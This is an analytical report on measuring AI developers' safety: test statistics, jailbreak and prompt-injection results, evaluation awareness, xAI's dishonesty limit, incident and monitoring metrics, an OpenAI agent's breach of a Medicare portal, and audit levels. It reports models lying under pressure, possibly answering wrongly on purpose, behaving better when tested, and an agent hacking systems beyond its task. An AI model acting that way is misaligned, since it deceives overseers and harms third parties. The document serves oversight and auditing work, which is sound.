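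The behavioural column is the hardest to fill in, because the rate depends heavily on the scenario. xAI tests whether Grok will act against the people it works for when their plans are highly unethical, such as deliberately flooding a village. Grok 4.20 acted against the user in 14% of these tests, compared with 23% for Grok 4. The fall is informative if both models faced the same scenarios. But the 14% does not estimate how often Grok acts against users in ordinary use, where few people have such plans. It is also not obvious that the ideal rate is zero, since some people would want the model to intervene. A company needs to decide which behaviour it considers a failure before it sets a limit.

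### Results before and after safeguards

When a model refuses a question in a capability test, testers learn little about what it knows. They therefore need to test a version without safeguards as well as the protected product. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report both results. The first estimates what someone could do after stealing the model's weights or bypassing its safeguards, and the second shows how much the safeguards hinder someone who has done neither.

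Measuring only a model's dangerous knowledge, or only how reliably it refuses to share it, can mislead. A model that has dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses to share it may be safe to offer through a company's servers, but the company must then guard the weights closely. It should also hesitate to let customers fine-tune the model, because further training can remove its refusals. A model that has little dangerous knowledge but refuses almost nothing may be safe to release today, but its developer needs better safeguards before building a more capable one. The company should hold back a model that has dangerous knowledge and shares it freely. Bowen and colleagues consider a model a likely candidate for publishing the weights only if it lacks the knowledge and also refuses reliably.

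A review of company disclosures in March 2025 found that only OpenAI met this standard, with detailed results for both versions of its o1 model. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without saying how often they refused, and it published no results for the protected versions. Google had tested only the protected version of Gemini 1.5 and reported more frequent refusals than before, but gave no rate. Google's cloud customers could also fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, which made its safeguards easy to remove.

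Meta described its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without specifying which version it tested. In its cybersecurity tests, models supposedly running "without guardrails" still refused some requests. DeepSeek and Alibaba published no details of either kind of test. METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute mostly tested versions with guardrails, possibly because companies gave them little access to other versions.

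Bowen and colleagues also ran a small demonstration on four models. To estimate what the models knew, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which models almost never refuse. They then had a language model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on the chemistry questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Judged only on knowledge, o1 and GPT-4o would have looked about equally risky, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, compared with 10–15% for each of the other three models.

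The sample is too small to rank the three more cautious models. With 39 requests, an observed rate of 13% is consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 27%. GPT-4o's much higher rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

The demonstration also shows why a company should commit to its threshold before seeing the scores. A company that picks the threshold afterward can justify either releasing a model or withholding it. If 60% on the chemistry questions is unacceptable, OpenAI should have withheld GPT-4o until it had better safeguards, but if anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four models could be released.

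Bowen and colleagues argue that testing whether a model reliably refuses to help with a weapon is useful even if the model lacks the ability to help, because the test also shows whether the safeguards will be ready when a later model has that ability. This is their reply to the objection that a company needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model can't help or that it reliably won't. The reply is especially strong for an annual report, which should show whether safeguards keep pace with capabilities. They think strict access controls can deal with another objection, that an unprotected copy made for testing is itself worth stealing.

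Practice has since improved in places. For Grok 4.5, xAI reported cyber ability and refusals separately. With its safeguards off, the model scored 80.4% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored nearly 84%, but xAI took those scores from the competitors' system cards and used results without safeguards only "where available", so the comparison may mix models tested with and without safeguards.

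### What a clean result can rule out

If a safeguard's true failure rate is *p*, the probability that it passes all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* at which that probability is 5%. For large *n*, this bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. At 10 million uses a day, that means up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show it. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the company would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

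This calculation assumes that every use carries the same risk as a test trial. That may be roughly right for a fault that could arise in any session, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. It is wrong for requests about weapons, because they are a tiny share of all uses. If one use in 10,000 is such a request, the 10 million daily uses include 1,000 of them, and the same bound allows up to three failures a day. Developers should therefore state in their reports which uses the trials represent.

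Each report should also give the number of failures instead of a rounded rate. For Grok 4.20, xAI lists a violation rate of 0.00 on several thousand forbidden requests. If there were 4,000 requests, there could have been anywhere from 0 to 19 violations, because rates below 0.005 round to 0.00.

People who attack a model break the assumption that attempts are independent. Even if attempts were independent and each had a 0.3% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal and change the next prompt. Once a method works, they can reuse it and share it online, so one success may lead to thousands.

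Test trials can also be less independent than they look because they reuse the same attacks. xAI measures resistance partly with jailbreak templates, which are ready-made text that testers put around a forbidden request. If a company tried 20 templates on 100 requests each, it could report 2,000 trials but would have tested only 20 methods of attack, so the 3/*n* bound would be closer to 15% than to 0.15%. A report could also state how many hours skilled attackers needed to find a method that worked on most forbidden requests. This figure would vary with the attackers, but it would measure how hard the safeguards are to get around, which the company needs to know.

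Test results can depend on whether testers attack the system. xAI's input filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of plain requests for restricted biological knowledge, but 20% when testers added a prompt injection, which is text meant to override the system's instructions. For chemistry, the miss rate rose from zero to 12%. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) treated a system as acceptable for release if it answered less than 5% of restricted biology and chemistry queries, but did not specify whether that limit applied under attack. The filter's miss rates were below 5% without the prompt injection and above 5% with it. They don't prove that the system breached the limit, because the model might have refused some of the requests that the filter missed.

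Scores can also get much worse without the developer drawing attention to it. AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent with a prompt injection. The attacks succeeded 5% of the time against Grok 4.1 in its thinking mode and 33% against Grok 4.20. The card for the newer model omits the earlier figure and repeats, almost word for word, the old card's statement that safety training had greatly improved robustness. A change in the test set-up might account for some of the rise, but xAI mentions none. If the format had required last year's score beside the new one, xAI would have had to explain the increase.

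### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness. In its 2025 framework, xAI acknowledged that a model might change its behaviour "intentionally or unintentionally" if it could recognise a test.

In April 2026, xAI reported how often its models' output stated that they might be in a test. The rates came from an automated audit, in which software puts a model into detailed invented situations designed to provoke misconduct. They were 9% for Grok 4.20, 10% for Grok 4 and 8% for Grok 4.1. xAI called the rate "low but non-negligible" and warned that a model could detect a test without its output showing this.

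Tests that a model recognises without saying so are more worrying than those it openly recognises. In the same audit, Grok 4.20 acted against xAI in 4% of the relevant tests. If it recognised 9% of those tests and behaved well in all of them because it recognised them, its rate in the other 91% would be 4.4%, close to the published figure. If it silently recognised half the tests and behaved well in them, its rate in the rest would be 8%. If it recognised nearly all of them, the audit would provide almost no evidence of how it behaves outside tests. The share of tests it openly recognised therefore doesn't limit how large the error could be.

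Evaluation awareness also affects capability tests, since a deceptive model could give wrong answers on purpose. Bowen and colleagues concede that their proposal mainly addresses misuse and that capability tests may reveal little about a model that schemes.

Developers can make tests more realistic, as xAI did between versions of its audit, but each revision makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones. A reasonable compromise would be to run last year's model through the new test alongside this year's, so that readers could see how much of any change came from the test. Even realistic tests need checking against actual use, which is one purpose of incident rates.

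### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025, xAI's Risk Management Framework made a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" a condition for deploying a system. MASK is a public test of whether a model will lie under pressure. Testers give the model a reason to lie and record its answer. They then separately determine what it believes and check whether the answer contradicts that belief. xAI counts an answer as a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts them.

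This definition sensibly separates lies from mistakes. But it also excludes evasive answers and answers from a model with no stable belief on the subject, so a model could score better by becoming more evasive or more confused.

The rule was six days old when xAI published results for a model that failed it by a wide margin.

| Model | Date of results | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
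| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Autumn 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with thinking, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test |

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives the 71.9% openly. It explains that xAI built the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". Gallagher describes this as a claim that the threshold did not apply. In fact, the card neither mentions the threshold nor claims an exemption from it, and the framework contains no exception for coding models. xAI also acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, which was its reason for running most of the usual safety tests.

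xAI had a reasonable point about relevance. It ran MASK through a plain interface, without the software that lets the model work as a coding agent, so the 71.9% says little directly about lying during programming. It also suggested a partial cause: its safety training taught the model to answer anything that did not show clear criminal intent, which may have made it more willing to lie on request.

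But Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater risk when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent that lies about its work could hide a mistake or an unauthorised change. By July 2026, xAI had an internal test that compares what an agent reports having done with the actual state of the files. Grok 4.5 scored 84% for fully true reports. A limit based on that test would have suited Grok Code Fast 1 better than one based on MASK. xAI could have set such a limit or amended its rule before the release. Instead, it released the model in breach of the rule as written and explained only why the score did not matter.

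Grok 4 Fast passed or failed depending on whether reasoning was turned on, and the framework did not specify which setting counted. Microsoft Azure's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, gives dishonesty rates of 47% with reasoning and 63% without.

Grok 4.1 came next, and its thinking version scored 49%, just under the limit. xAI lists this figure as the dishonesty rate, though Gallagher mistakenly calls it an honesty rate. It is based on 1,000 questions, and xAI gives no margin of error. If the questions are treated as a sample of the situations in which a model might lie, the 95% range is about 46% to 52%. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below half, xAI would have needed a score of roughly 47% or lower. Only the version without thinking, which scored 46%, would have passed that stricter test. Both versions complied with the rule, because it covered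 only the score on MASK itself.

xAI reported a large improvement for Grok 4.20, to 27%, but on a modified version of MASK. It set the result beside Grok 4's old figure of 43% without saying whether Grok 4 had taken the modified test, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Grok 4.20 can also run as several cooperating agents. xAI gave no MASK result for that mode because the test's instructions interfered with those of the individual agents. It released the mode anyway, although nobody could tell whether it met the limit.

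The limit may never have offered much protection. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. The limit was also lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the test situations would pass. Still, the rule was easier to check than most company promises, because anyone who read two public documents could see that xAI had broken it.

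xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), issued at the end of December to comply with California's SB 53, kept the limit unchanged. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 dropped it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) still refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no numbers for them, and it leaves the final decision to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Considering more evidence is an improvement on relying on one narrow test. xAI could have done so while keeping a numerical limit as a minimum. Under the new wording, it could release another model with a score of 71.9%, and outsiders would have no stated limit to hold it to.

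## Measures taken from incidents and company conduct

A developer can also report figures from its own records, without testing a model. These include how often its agents misbehaved at work, how long the company took to tell anyone, how often it broke its own rules and how much it spent on safety. A model can't distort these figures by recognising a test and behaving well in it. But the company keeps the records, so it has other ways to make the figures look better.

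| Measure | How to count it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident rate | Incidents of a stated severity, divided by monitored agent-hours | Narrow the definition, merge several incidents into one, or use a weaker monitor |
| Monitoring coverage | Agent-hours that a monitor checked, divided by all agent-hours in every tool | Leave out tools the monitor can't read |
| Disclosure delay | Days from the first internal record of an incident to the first notice to those affected | Start the clock when the investigation ends |
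| Releases evaluated beforehand | Models that went through every test in the framework before anyone used them, divided by all models in use | Call a new model an update, or add many trivial releases |
| Deviations | Departures from the safety framework, next to the number of checkable promises in it | Write vaguer promises, or amend a rule just before breaking it |
| Safety staff and compute | People and computing power on listed kinds of safety work, as totals and as shares | Relabel product work as safety, or pick a favourable week |

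Several of these measures resemble proposals in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes 14 measures to track how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. It recommends reading them together because none is reliable alone. For example, a fall in a company's incident rate is good news only if its monitors still cover as much and detect incidents as reliably as before.

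### Releases, rules and resources

The share of releases that a company evaluated beforehand depends on what it calls a release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI could count those tests as done beforehand if a release means only a public launch, but not if it includes internal use. OpenAI was also the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so ranking companies on this point would penalise it for disclosing.

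Trivial releases can inflate the share of releases that were fully tested. A company that launches one major model untested and 19 small updates fully tested can report 95%. Naming every release that missed a test would prevent this.

Counting only deviations rewards vague rules. Suppose one company makes 80 promises that an outsider could check and keeps 74, while its rival makes five and keeps them all. The first company would look worse, with six deviations to its rival's none, despite keeping far more checkable promises. A company can also avoid a deviation by removing a rule before breaking it. xAI would have had no deviation to explain over Grok Code Fast 1 if it had dropped its limit on lying before that release instead of ten months later.

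Figures on staff and computing power measure effort, not safety. Anthropic published some in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. Within AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on people than computing power. One week is a small sample, and a company that knew the week in advance could schedule its safety experiments for then.

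The share of a developer's computing power used for safety work can fall even as that work grows. If safety work doubles from 6 to 12 units of computing power while the total grows from 100 to 300, its share drops from 6% to 4%. The drop may still matter, since the other 288 units probably produce more capable models that need more safety work. Readers need both the total and the share to judge a developer's safety effort.

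Headcount is easier to manipulate, because a company can quickly raise it by moving content moderators into the safety department. Chan and colleagues also propose reporting how senior a company's researchers are. It would help to know how many safety staff can delay a launch.

### Two companies with different monitors

The two companies in this example are invented, but the scale is realistic. An agent-hour is one AI agent working for one hour. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, which comes to about 22 million agent-hours that month.

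| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 12 | 4 |
| Agent-hours | 40 million | 5 million |
| Share monitored | 90% | 20% |
| Monitored agent-hours | 36 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per million monitored hours | 0.33 | 4 |
| 95% interval | 0.17 to 0.58 | 1.1 to 10.2 |

Company B reported a third as many incidents as A, but its rate is twelve times as high.

The intervals are based on a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events that happen at a constant rate. On that basis, A's 12 incidents are consistent with an expected number from 6.2 to 21, and dividing those limits by 36 million hours gives the range in the table. B's four incidents are consistent with an expected number from 1.1 to 10.2. The "twelve times" ratio is therefore rough, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 40. If several incidents had a common cause, such as one faulty tool,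 the true uncertainty would be larger.

The comparison also assumes that monitored hours are typical of all hours. If they are, A had about 13 incidents in total and B had about 20, most of which B never detected. But B may have monitored the riskiest fifth of its work. If nothing went wrong in either company's unmonitored hours, the rates would be 0.3 and 0.8 per million, and with so few incidents, chance alone could explain the difference. Or B may have left its riskiest work unmonitored, in which case its true rate is above 4 per million.

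B could remove this doubt by choosing at random which hours to monitor. Checking afterwards takes much more work, because at a rate of four incidents per million hours, an auditor would have to search about a million hours of saved logs to find four incidents.

Raw counts make a company look worse when it monitors more of its agents' hours. If B raised its coverage from 20% to 90% and its agents behaved as before, it would expect to report 18 incidents instead of 4. A newspaper could truthfully write that B's reported incidents had more than quadrupled, although its rate per monitored hour had not changed. A could cut its count from 12 to about 3 by monitoring only 20% of its hours.

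Dividing by monitored hours removes the incentive to switch monitors off, but a company can still look safer by running a monitor that misses incidents. Chan and colleagues describe a test that would help. The company instructs an AI system to sabotage work in a copy of its research environment, then measures how often its monitors catch the sabotage. If A's monitor catches 90% of such attempts and B's catches 50%, the corrected rates are 0.37 and 8. The correction is rough, because a model that sabotages work on instruction may act differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

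The definition of an incident can change the rate far more than this. Anthropic's monitor checks each action on its most-used platform before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked the action in about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. If each blocked action counted as an incident, Anthropic would have nearly 1,000 incidents per million agent-hours, over 200 times B's rate, because its safeguard had worked. Companies should therefore report actions that a safeguard stopped separately from those that got through, and grade both by severity.

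"Monitored" needs a definition too. Anthropic's figure of 100% applies only to that one platform, and the monitor is automatic. A separate system reviews agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. Another company might count its agents as monitored only if a person had looked at a sample of their work, and its coverage would look much lower.

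Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures on AI sabotage and similar incidents confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Companies might then report more freely, but the public couldn't compare one company with another.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament that November. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that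 the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

The length of a notification delay depends on the event from which it is measured. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from the breach to the email, but it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. In a single time zone, the gap is 83 days. The delay from discovery to notice was at least 29 days. Measured from the end of OpenAI's investigation, it might have been close to zero. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to give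 the agencies a detailed account once the investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The 83-day delay includes two failures. For up to 54 days OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, which better monitoring might have prevented. For at least another 29 days it knew and chose not to tell the Australians. Reporting only the total would hide how much of the delay was deliberate, while reporting only the 29 days would favour companies that don't look for incidents, because an incident that nobody discovers has no disclosure delay.

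OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Without the review, it might have had no Medicare incident to report. The review uncovered the breach about two months after it happened, and companies will discover some incidents after the reporting year has closed. They should add these incidents to the year in which they occurred and correct that year's rate.

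The measure also needs a rule for when the reporting time ends. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and Information Age found that the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity offices learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI could have chosen a better address, but it is not responsible for the whole nine days. A fair record would give both the time the company sent its notice and the time the recipient acknowledged it.

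Bot Mutiny counts four Australian government systems that the model reached, so OpenAI could report one incident or four. The report should give the longest disclosure delay as well as the median, because a company that gave only the median could hide a case like this one among many prompt disclosures. If it disclosed nine incidents after one day each and a tenth after 100 days, the median would still be one day.

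### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic calls this measure its R&D Automation Index and plans to publish it regularly.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI performs large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none had reached AL5.

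IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal documents and messages from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then assigned the automation level.

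Anthropic defined the measure and supplied the records, and its own model did the rating. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method across companies. The copy of Claude that did the rating may share the blind spots of the copy that did the research. The written records may also mislead both copies by exaggerating how much Claude did alone, because an agent logs everything it does, while a researcher who redirects a project in conversation may leave no trace.

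The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. The headline figure counts only work at AL4 or above, so it stays near zero while tasks move up from AL1 to AL3, then climbs quickly as they reach AL4. Most of Anthropic's work now appears to be at AL3, so a modest improvement in Claude, or a slightly more generous rater, could raise the headline figure sharply. Publishing the share of work at every level would show the movement below AL4 as well.

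A company might want to bias such a figure in either direction. A high figure might impress investors, but it could also suggest that the company had crossed a danger threshold in its own safety framework. Outsiders therefore can't assume that any error makes the company look better.

Outside reviewers who had not seen Claude's ratings could check them by rating 400 randomly chosen tasks from the original records. If they rated 26% at AL4 or above, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, which is small compared with the reported rise of 25 points. They would also need to check Anthropic's list of tasks, because their results would depend on it.

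ARI would accept an index like this only as a supplement to figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work. Anthropic had used another in-house measure, a staff survey, to argue that its models did not yet pose a serious risk through automated research. METR (2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

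The index also does not measure the speed of research, although readers may take it that way. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. METR later studied speed directly, using interviews with Anthropic's researchers and test scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a wide uncertainty range, from about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

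METR's estimate is better evidence about pace than the index, because METR reached its own conclusions and saw data that outsiders normally don't. But the public can't fully check it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" to protect commercial secrets and to avoid showing others how to go faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify.

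### A single grade for each company

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index combines measures of company conduct into one grade. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains they knew best.

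Each reviewer read the evidence for a domain, decided which of its indicators mattered most and gave the whole domain one grade, rather than scoring each of the 37 indicators. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (4 for an A, 3 for a B and so on) and averaged them across reviewers to get a score for each domain. It then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
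|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
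| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | New | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute gives its grade as C in the table of results but C+ in the accompanying text. OpenAI's apparent fall since the previous edition may be tiny.

The overall grade also lets strength in one domain offset weakness in another. Anthropic's C+ includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A reader concerned mainly about loss of control would learn more from the D+ than from the overall grade. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so the four indicators on existential safety together weigh as much as the ten on information sharing.

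Changing the weights would make little difference at the top of the ranking, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. The order lower down depends more on the weights. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rank above xAI largely because of their grades for current harms. Without that domain, their lead would shrink from more than 0.2 points to less than 0.1, and xAI might overtake them.

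Letting expert reviewers choose their own weights has advantages. With a fixed formula, a company could raise its score by improving whichever indicators were easiest. Reviewers can also give more weight to a serious failure that a formula would treat as one of 37 items. But two reviewers may both give a C for different reasons, and since the institute keeps individual grades confidential, a company can't be sure which change would have raised its score. The index also doesn't claim to produce the same result regardless of who does the grading, as a standard measure should.

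Comparisons between editions have a similar weakness. The July edition added a reviewer and two indicators in the current harms domain, one on safety incidents and one on military use. xAI got an F in that domain, and reviewers criticised it for Grok's reported generation of child sexual abuse material on a large scale. For the first time, xAI also didn't return the survey. The drop in its overall grade from D to F could therefore reflect worse conduct, a broader definition of harm or missing survey answers, and the grade doesn't distinguish between them.

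The index also depends on what companies make public. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It could not assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing information. Some found little to evaluate in the treatment of whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there.

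The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, 15 days before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. Collecting evidence for three more months would still not have covered the incident, because OpenAI had not yet told the Australian government about it.

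## How an auditor would check the report

The Future of Life Institute has to take companies' official reports as truthful. An auditor would check them against the company's private records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for doing so. Some of its nearly 50 authors work for METR and other organisations that already assess AI models, so they have experience of this work but also stand to benefit from more of it.

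### One claim, from sentence to opinion

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer whose monitor could not read a new coding tool, states in its annual report, "We evaluated every model before internal deployment." Nobody can test that claim until someone defines its terms. A fine-tuned copy of an old model may or may not count as a model. An evaluation could mean every test in Larkfield's framework or an afternoon of trial questions. Internal deployment could begin when one research team tries the model or when the whole staff gets access.

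The auditor therefore rewrites the claim as "For every model version that anyone outside the testing team used last year, Larkfield completed all the tests in its framework before the first such use." The auditor also writes down what will count as an exception. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to register their questions, measures and criteria before seeing any results, as scientists do for some experiments.

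Next, the auditor needs a complete list of models to check. Larkfield's release log contains 118 versions. The auditor compares the release log with the logs of the servers that run the models and finds two more versions, which a research team had been using without registering them.

Software can then compare the dates for all 120 versions. In 116 cases the tests finished before staff began using the model, and in four they did not. A date shows only that someone filed a result, so to find out whether the tests were complete, the auditor picks 40 of the 116 at random, opens their full evaluation records and finds nothing wrong. This is reassuring, but it does not justify the word "every", because up to six of the 116 could still have incomplete tests, at the usual 95% confidence level.

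A tester tells the auditor in an interview that the team ran short of time before one launch and copied the biology scores from an earlier version of the model. The sample missed this case. The auditor also reruns some of Larkfield's tests on saved copies of six models and adds questions that Larkfield has never seen. The scores match Larkfield's within the margin of error, so the recorded results for those models are probably genuine.

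Larkfield then gets a draft and a chance to correct it. Larkfield shows that the early user in one of the four late cases belonged to the testing team, and that the staff directory was out of date. The auditor confirms this and drops the case. Larkfield also wants the finding on the copied biology scores removed, because the two versions barely differed. The auditor keeps the finding because Larkfield is disputing how much the exception matters, not correcting a fact, and prints Larkfield's reply beside it. Brundage and colleagues would send unresolved disputes to arbitration, and would have the auditor draw an adverse conclusion if a company refused access without a good reason.

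The auditor's final opinion is that the claim is false as written. Staff used three of the 120 versions before testing was complete, and a fourth had biology scores from another model. The auditor lists the 40 records and six reruns, and says that it relied on Larkfield's server logs and can't rule out that models ran on other machines. It recommends that the servers be set to block any model without a completed test record. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, Larkfield's board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

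### True, followed and adequate

Larkfield may have made a false claim in its annual report without breaking its own rules. Its framework might let staff use a model for a week before the tests finish if the head of security agrees. In that case, Larkfield followed its framework on that point if the head of security approved all three early uses.

A company could also make only true claims and follow its framework fully while using tests too weak to detect a dangerous model. An auditor of Grok Code Fast 1 could have confirmed xAI's published dishonesty rate and found that the release broke xAI's own limit, but would still have had to decide whether the limit was sensible.

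Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both verification, which means checking claims, and evaluation, which means judging a company's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI exist yet. An auditor therefore has to rely largely on expert judgement to decide whether a framework is adequate, and two competent auditors could disagree.

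Auditors should state in each opinion which of these questions it answers, because many readers will take "audited" to mean "safe". Financial auditors call a similar problem the expectations gap. The public tends to believe that a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, but the auditor has promised much less.

### Four levels of assurance

The value of an auditor's opinion depends on what the auditor saw and what they had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit.

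| Level | Time and access | Taken on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Most of what the company states | One system shows no glaring faults | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own tests give the reported results, and practice matches policy in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
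| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, any relevant document or person | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no large undisclosed training run and is concealing little | Perhaps early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks or broken well-studied cryptography | The company complies, even if it has tried to cheat | Perhaps late 2027, with investment |

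The Larkfield audit was roughly AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor would have examined only a single system, so they could not have tested a claim about every model and would have had to accept Larkfield's list. At AAL-3, the auditor would also have traced how Larkfield used its computing power, to find any large training run that had produced an unlisted model. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have accounted for the possibility that Larkfield had forged its logs.

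Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those that had a system within three months of the best at some point in the past year. They don't specify who should undergo the two higher levels, but suggest AAL-4 may eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

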